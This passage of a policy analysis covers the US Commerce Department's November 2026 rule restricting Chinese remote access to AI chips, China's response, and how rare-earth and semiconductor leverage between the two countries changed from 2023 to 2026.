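| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 12,000,000 ÷ 20,900 | about 570 |
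| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 | about 330 |

This is a small allowance for a large technology company. BIS had approved sales of 150,000 chips to ByteDance alone, about 200 times the H200 figure. The threshold is also about 1.5% of the 790 million units that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to each middle-tier country. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates that allocation to roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

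Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 500 H200s at one site, the total is 7.9 million units, below the threshold. If it rents another 300 at a linked site, the total rises to 12.6 million and the control applies to both sites.

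Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media, because it does not consider them the same security threat.

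### Licences for five more countries and a stricter foundry test

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS said the risk of buyers illegally passing on the chips is higher in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. BIS threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

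The other change tightens the foundry rule of January 2025, under which BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data centre chips. A BIS notice of April 2026 describes three ways to overcome that presumption, all involving approved or authorised companies. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome it when the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised and it or its parent is based in a country for which such chips require a licence. This gives the US government more control over orders that companies from those countries place with foundries elsewhere.

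The rule had commercial effects within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, relayed reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Nanos and colleagues also identified a remaining gap, since Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

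### Why Washington acted in November

Pressure for such a rule had been building for more than a year. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House passed it. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported that the administration might share a draft rule with industry as soon as September.

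The immediate pressure for the rule came from a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's shipments to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections, and advocates of a harder line on China were gaining support in Washington. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

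BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Treasury Secretary Bessent had negotiated the extension of the truce with China in September, so his department can hardly have overlooked how Beijing might respond.

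### China threatens countermeasures and extends the mineral pause

China objected on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

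This was a weak attempt at compellence by Schelling's standards, because the ministry named neither a penalty nor a deadline. In October 2025, by contrast, China had published detailed controls and a start date for the main ones.

Trump and Xi's summit went ahead on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen. Ng reported that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", and Xi spoke of managing differences. The year before, Trump had questioned whether there was any reason to meet Xi after China announced its October controls, but Xi made no such threat over the American rule.

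On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Licence applications to supply them with any item subject to US export rules face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any diversion had occurred.

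The next day, China extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States. The pause was due to end on 27 November and now runs until 27 January 2027. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, points out that China could have retaliated by letting the pause expire, without announcing anything new. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped to meet a pledge from the Beijing summit in May.

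By early December, almost three weeks after BIS released the remote-access rule, China was not known to have taken any countermeasure against it. China had acted sooner after two earlier US measures. It banned gallium sales one day after the American package of December 2024, and announced its October 2025 controls ten days after the affiliates rule. It had also retaliated during the truce, blacklisting ten American companies in June 2026 in response to the Pentagon's list.

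### Did deterrence fail?

Chinese countermeasures did not deter Washington from issuing the November 2026 rule. Washington acted while China could still restrict rare earths and the truce was about to come up for renewal. Deterrence also failed with the Megaspeed listing, which came six days after an explicit Chinese threat.

Before BIS issued the rule, Beijing had repeatedly told Washington that it considered new export controls incompatible with a stable relationship, as Cutler observed, and it had responded to earlier controls. China may not have threatened to retaliate against this particular rule, but the reports from August 2026 gave it time to issue a warning. It either missed that opportunity to deter the rule or warned Washington in private without success.

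China's failure to prevent the November 2026 rule also limits what can be inferred from Washington's earlier restraint. Washington held back when doing so carried little political risk at home, and acted once Congress, the press and cabinet members were accusing the administration of being too lax. China's leverage seems to have increased how much political pressure was needed to produce a chip rule, without making one impossible.

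### Did Chinese pressure delay or soften the rule?

The best evidence of delay comes from Trump. On the day BIS released the rule, he acknowledged the dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments over Megaspeed, and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. He added that he understood "both sides of it". Presidents rarely say publicly that fear of China's reaction may have held up an export restriction. The statement is more credible because it was awkward for a member of Trump's own cabinet, although it also gave Lutnick a more respectable excuse than negligence.

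However, Trump was speaking about restrictions on one company, and he put it as a possibility. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account that evening. They said Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected the company with the Singapore authorities in June 2025, and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Officials sometimes delay listing a company to avoid disrupting a criminal case.

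The evidence that Washington held back the remote-access rule is circumstantial. BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and issued one eighteen months later. A draft was apparently close to ready by August 2026, Xi visited Washington in September, and the rule came out in November, after the midterm elections. Officials may have held it back for Xi's visit, but three months is also a normal amount of time for several departments to finish a complicated rule.

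There is less evidence that Chinese pressure softened the terms. The threshold, the case-by-case review and the exemption for recommender systems make the rule milder than it could have been. But these features also suit cloud companies, chipmakers and the governments of the five countries, and neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have linked them to Chinese demands. BIS had already adopted case-by-case review for H200 sales in January.

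The choice of what to restrict may reflect the truce more clearly. A week before it released the rule, BIS had extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, which the truce names. The remote-access rule concerns a subject the truce does not mention, and BIS presented it as "a logical extension of existing controls". Washington could therefore argue that it had kept its promises. If American officials chose the measure partly for that reason, Chinese leverage influenced which rule they issued but did not stop them from issuing one.

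### Is Beijing holding its answer back?

Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing had many options but was "having some patience" while Washington decided what to do. He said the response would depend on how much the American measures harmed Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move went further.

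Such statements are easy to make, and a government that had decided not to respond would probably encourage them too. But Beijing has plausible reasons to wait. Bloomberg reports that Xi wants stable relations with the United States ahead of a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. The rule's harm to Chinese companies, which had expected to rent a large share of their advanced computing power abroad, also depends on how BIS handles licences.

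Beijing may also have seen less need to retaliate because it still trusted Trump. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during the controversy, returned after Trump lobbied the company on his behalf. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought this reassured Beijing that Trump still believed in selling technology to China. He suggested that China might have announced the mineral extension several days early as a message to Trump, though it had probably planned the extension before Huang's return. Bloomberg found no evidence connecting the extension to Huang's return, and Zhao rejected the idea that the extension was a reward.

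China could have renewed the mineral pause for a full year, as it did in 2025, but chose two months, which fits the idea that Beijing is waiting. On 9 November it had also extended for two months its suspension of penalties on 16 American entities on its export-control list (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and on 11 on its unreliable entity list (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). Those decisions came before the American rule and matched the new length of the truce, so they were not a response to the rule. But they mean that most of China's suspended measures can return in January without new legislation or an announcement.

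If Beijing is waiting, it is too early to tell whether the remote-access rule will last. The rule was less than three weeks old in early December, whereas Washington suspended the affiliates rule about six weeks after issuing it, once China had announced a large countermeasure. Suspending the remote-access rule in January in exchange for a longer truce would be a second case of compellence, even though deterrence had failed in November. The US timetable allows such a bargain. The truce ends on 10 January and the mineral pause on 27 January, but existing data centres have until 17 February to obtain their licences, so BIS could still be deciding how strictly to apply the rule while the two governments negotiate.

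## How mutual leverage changed between 2023 and 2026

In January 2027, what the United States and China can obtain from each other depends on how badly each can still hurt the other. Between 2023 and late 2026, China's control over rare earths weakened slightly, while US control over AI computing power weakened mainly where Washington itself issued licences. China's bargaining position still improved because in 2025 it showed that it would restrict rare earth supplies, which stops factories within weeks, whereas chip controls take years to do their full damage.

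Leverage is the ability to inflict harm that the other side cannot soon avoid, while keeping the harm to oneself bearable. It depends on how much of the supply a government controls, how long the other side would need to replace that supply, how much cutting it off would hurt the government itself, and how willing the government is to do so. Weakness in one of these can cancel strength in the others. For instance, a near-monopoly is of little use to a government that cannot bear the losses from halting sales.

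### China's hold on rare earths

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks the four rare earths used in magnets. At each step from the mine to the finished magnet, China's share rises and alternatives become scarcer.

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing non-Chinese producers could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% |
| Refining | 91% | 25% |
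| Magnets | 94% | Well below 20% |

The last column includes planned expansions but not entirely new projects. New projects would help, but most of the money is going into mines. Even if companies build everything they have announced, refineries outside China could process only about two thirds of what the mines there produce in 2035, and magnet factories could use about one third.

China's share of refining has begun to fall. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts it at over 90% in 2023 and 85% in 2025, after new projects opened in the United States and output rose in Malaysia. The agency projects 70% for 2035 if other projects open on schedule. But China refines close to 100% of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, according to *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer, 2026). Most of the metals it has placed under export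 licensing since April 2025 are heavy rare earths.

The US government has responded partly by becoming an investor. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a policy paper on American dependence on Chinese rare earths, describes the Pentagon's July 2025 deal with MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California. The Pentagon took a stake of about 15%, becoming the company's largest shareholder, and guaranteed it $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, with the government paying the difference if the market price is lower. The mine's previous owner, Molycorp, had no such protection and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed, partly because of Chinese overproduction. But the guarantee covers two light rare earths, so it does little for the heavy ones.

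From 1 January 2027, American law will also bar the Pentagon from buying the main types of rare earth magnet if any stage of their production took place in China. The ban guarantees new producers a customer, but it will also cause a shortage for any defence company that has not found another supplier by then. The policy paper forecasts that most American and allied projects will not reach full scale until around 2035.

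Stockpiles could help sooner. Industrial Info's *IEA Highlights Strengthening Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026) reported that President Trump announced a $12 billion public-private plan early in 2026 to buy minerals for civilian industry. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of the magnet materials imported by all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of a shortage. But the stockpiles would be hard to fill because most of the material would have to come from China. Teer points out that Beijing has limited how much foreign buyers can put aside by keeping exports low.

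### Magnet exports in 2026

China's magnet exports in 2026 suggest that it was putting pressure on particular buyers. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that worldwide exports reached a record in the first half of the year, while China held back supplies to the United States and, from January, to Japan.

In August, China shipped 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). July's shipments were therefore about 640 tonnes, slightly more than the monthly average of 622 tonnes before licensing began. August's were 18% below that average. One low month could be ordinary variation, so these figures alone are weak evidence that China was deliberately restricting exports.

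Total tonnage can also look normal while some buyers go short, because China requires export licenses for only certain kinds of magnet. The American account of the May 2026 Beijing summit is better evidence of continuing shortages. Washington was still negotiating for minerals more than six months after the Busan truce, and according to that account, China promised to address American concerns about supplies of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.

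Exports of the metals and compounds themselves fell 8.7% by weight in January to October 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, according to a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). The 2025 period already included the worst of the shortage.

### How long a carmaker can hold out

The number of weeks a carmaker can keep producing during a magnet shortage is its stock, in weeks of normal use, divided by the missing share of deliveries. A plant with six weeks of magnets would stop after six weeks if no deliveries arrived and after twelve if half of them did. A ten-week licensing delay would therefore halt production for four weeks in the first case and not at all in the second.

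A more realistic calculation uses the American import figures for 2025. It assumes that a carmaker's deliveries fell in proportion to China's total magnet shipments to the United States, and that the normal total was 622 tonnes a month.

| Month in 2025 | Deliveries as a share of normal | Stock used, in months of normal production |
|---|---|---|
| April | 40% | 0.60 |
| May | 7% | 0.93 |
| June | 57% | 0.43 |
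| July | Almost 100% | Almost none |
| Total | | 1.96 |

A company that began April with one month's stock would have run out around 13 May, while one with two months' stock would have had barely enough. Ford idled its Chicago plant for a week in May, which fits this estimate, although it does not account for the weeks shipments spend at sea or the stocks held by parts makers.

Two months of extra magnets would not have cost much, since rare earths account for less than 1% of a car's value. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) reports that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid models. That would cover six squeezes like the one in 2025, though it would not last until 2035. Stockpiles give companies, and the governments they lobby, more time to negotiate, but they do not end the companies' dependence.

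### The American hold on computing power

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's output for the year equals 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's main problem is memory. It needs high-bandwidth memory for its best chips, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI divides Huawei's production for 2026 by the source of the memory:

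| Memory in the chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of it before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that reserve to run out in 2026. The stockpile delayed the shortage by up to two years, much as a carmaker's stock of magnets delays a magnet shortage. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

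Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory is growing fast. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the silicon wafers it devotes to this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Huawei's chips are falling further behind in performance. Nvidia's B300 already performs about seven times as many operations per second as Huawei's best chip, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027.

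The equipment controls explain much of this. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC cannot match the density of Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI does not expect China to make such machines until after 2030. Camba puts the American and allied share of the world's chipmaking equipment at about 90%.

The shortage also limits the size of Chinese data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of the largest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, which should grow to 141,000 by early 2028. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. This comparison is weak evidence about national totals because China can spread its chips over many sites, but the shortage still limits how many chips it has overall.

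Smuggling adds to the Chinese total. Camba cites a working paper in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The median estimate was about 140,000, or 6% to 10% of the country's AI computing capacity. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, a practice the remote-access rule now restricts.

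Licensed sales could have mattered far more than smuggling. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 were all H200s, their combined processing power would have matched that of Huawei's entire output for the year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. American licensing policy therefore threatened US leverage more than Chinese chip production did, and for much of 2026 Beijing's import limits helped preserve that leverage.

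### Cost and will

China loses very little export revenue by withholding rare earths. It exported $82 million worth in October 2026, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026), compared with $19.7 billion for cars. Rare earths made up about 0.02% of its exports that month, excluding magnets, which customs officials count separately. Chinese manufacturers may even gain from the restrictions. The IEA found that in spring 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

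*Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, a paper from the conservative American environmental group C3 Solutions, argues that China built its minerals industry for economic reasons and loses some of the benefits over time when it uses the industry as a weapon, which is likely to limit how far Beijing will go. Teer similarly thinks Beijing avoids cutting off supplies completely because that would set off an all-out effort to replace them.

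The direct cost of chip controls to the United States is lost sales, which fall on a small number of companies. Since 2025, Chinese retaliation has been the larger worry. The IEA estimates that China's suspended controls of October 2025 would put more than $1.5 trillion a year of American production at risk. This figure is the value of goods that depend on rare earths, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The USGS estimate for gallium and germanium, which allowed for stocks and other suppliers, was much lower.

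Both governments used their leverage freely in mid-2025. China slowed its rare earth permits, while Washington restricted design software and, as CSIS notes, suspended licences it had already issued for machine tools and aviation equipment. By late 2026, both had become more careful.

| | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: share | Over 90% of rare earth refining | About 85% | Probably slightly lower |
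| China: time to replace | Over a decade, with little public money | About a decade, with more public money | Past 2035 for most magnets |
| China: cost of use | Low | Low at first, higher later | Low at first, higher later |
| China: will | Licences for gallium, germanium and graphite | Slow rare earth permits for every country | Selective squeeze; wider controls in reserve |
| US: share | China had no AI chips of equal quality | Huawei relied heavily on foreign parts | Huawei's output under 4% of Nvidia's |
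| US: time to replace | Years | Years, with a memory stockpile to delay the shortage | Memory partly by 2028; lithography after 2030 |
| US: cost of use | Lost sales | Lost sales and magnet shortages | Lost sales and the risk of new shortages |
| US: will | Wider chip controls | New curbs, withdrawn within weeks | H200 licences, then the remote-access rule |

Shares of supply changed less than the harm the United States risked by using its own controls. In 2023, it could tighten a chip rule and expect China to respond with mineral restrictions that American industry would hardly notice. By mid-2025, it had to consider that China's response could close car plants.

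### Competing forecasts

Camba, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2026 that if both sides used their leverage to the limit, "rare earth coercion burns out while semiconductor leverage compounds over time." A rare earth shortage raises prices, which brings in governments and investors and so creates new suppliers. American chips, however, keep improving, which makes it harder for China to catch up.

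Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chips will fall further behind even as its memory supply grows, which supports the second half of this forecast. The first half seems right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed. Camba describes the techniques for processing rare earths as widely available, but the IEA reports equipment bottlenecks. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for an important step in making high-performance magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much.

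Camba also argues that restrictions hurt Chinese manufacturers, citing a 40% rise in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025. But China's April licensing requirements did not cover those two metals, and for the metals they did cover, the price gap with Europe shows that foreign buyers bore most of the cost.

A more basic problem with the forecast is that a negotiation may last only weeks, so China could win concessions in 2027 even if its hold does not last through the 2030s. Camba accepts that Beijing had already used that hold to obtain the pause in the affiliates rule.

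Teer, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, expects Chinese leverage to grow. That leverage extends beyond rare earths. China mines or refines at least 70% of the world's supply of 17 of the 34 materials the EU classes as critical, and its list of dual-use goods has more than 800 entries, including chemicals and semiconductor wafers. *Chained to China* (2025), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise judged that China seemed ready to use such chokepoints more often.

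*Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer 2026) calls the Busan détente a façade because China kept its earlier licensing rules and held exports of most controlled materials well below normal. Washington had to seek promises in May, which supports this view, but the record magnet exports of early 2026 do not support it, at least for customers outside the United States and Japan.

A long list of chokepoints also exaggerates China's leverage, because it measures only the share of supply. Using some of them would hurt China too. Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* contrasts rare earths, which Beijing can restrict with uniquely little harm to itself, with batteries, where it has far more to lose. China's suspended October controls do cover lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January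 10* (2026).

In a May 2026 paper, Teer wrote that Chinese pressure had halted all new American restrictions on technology transfers. This fairly described the preceding months, but it stopped being true in November, when BIS issued the remote-access rule.

Ely Ratner, a former Pentagon official, and Nick Danby believe that the United States had more leverage than it used. Ratner and Danby (2026), in *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, argue that Beijing spent years working out where it could hurt Washington, while Washington prepared few options of its own. They point to several Chinese weaknesses:

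- Nearly 70% of China's foreign trade is in dollars or passes through dollar-based banks.
- China relies on foreign buyers to absorb its factories' output, and ran a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025.
- It imports about three quarters of its crude oil, mostly by sea through narrow straits.

Restrictions on dollar payments would act quickly, unlike chip controls. But they would disrupt American and allied finance, and Ratner and Danby would reserve broad ones for extreme cases, such as an attack on an ally or mineral restrictions that seriously endanger the American economy. An oil blockade is a wartime measure. Neither gives the United States leverage in a dispute over export licences, because the harm to the United States would be out of proportion to the dispute.

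The June 2026 proposals on chips are more usable. They call for action against unlisted subsidiaries, cloud access to American chips, and the servicing of older chipmaking machines in China. Washington had already written a rule on subsidiaries and then suspended it, and it restricted cloud access five months later. The MATCH Act would tighten the limits on servicing. In these cases Washington had the means to apply pressure but lacked either the will to bear Chinese retaliation or the agreement of its allies.

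Chinese accounts emphasise keeping a threat available. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described a "re-escalation switch", which is leverage that works without further use. In 2020 Xi called for "assassin's mace" technologies, meaning ones that give their owner a decisive advantage in a high-stakes conflict. On that view, Beijing would be unwise to use its hold on rare earths against every American chip rule.

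### Does using a chokepoint speed up its replacement?

Export cutoffs push buyers to find other suppliers, but the effort can fade. After China halted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japanese state support helped the Australian company Lynas start mining, and Japan eventually cut its demand for rare earths by 30%. Then prices fell, Molycorp failed, and most foreign manufacturers kept buying from China. China's hold on the market still grew, with its share of world magnet production rising from about 50% in 2005 to 94% in 2024.

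Governments have reacted more strongly this time. Public finance commitments for critical minerals in advanced economies reached about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, though the IEA warns that governments have yet to pay out much of it. Private investors remain cautious. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025, and a refinery outside China costs 20% to 150% more to build than one in China.

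Rare earth customers could afford to pay for suppliers outside China. The IEA estimates that building enough capacity for magnet rare earths outside China would cost about $60 billion over ten years, and that if rare earth prices tripled, a car would cost only 0.1% more. Price guarantees like MP Materials' can keep new producers in business if China lowers its prices again, but they cannot quickly provide the machines and skilled workers those producers lack.

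Chip controls have a similar effect on China, but the effect is harder to isolate because Beijing was already trying to replace American technology. Ratner and Danby say that China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry over more than a decade. They concede that the controls may have hastened this effort, but argue that the controls also forced China to pay more for worse results. The memory figures fit both claims, since CXMT is due to increase its wafer capacity for high-bandwidth memory twentyfold by 2028, but Huawei will probably still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it depends on Chinese memory.

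How quickly each side can replace what the other restricts also affects how each should use its leverage. Washington's control on memory will probably weaken from about 2028, so it has a reason to trade that control early or to rely more on the equipment rules, which should last longer. Beijing can expect its leverage over magnets to last through several more rounds of talks, provided it does not alarm customers so much that they pay any price for a replacement.
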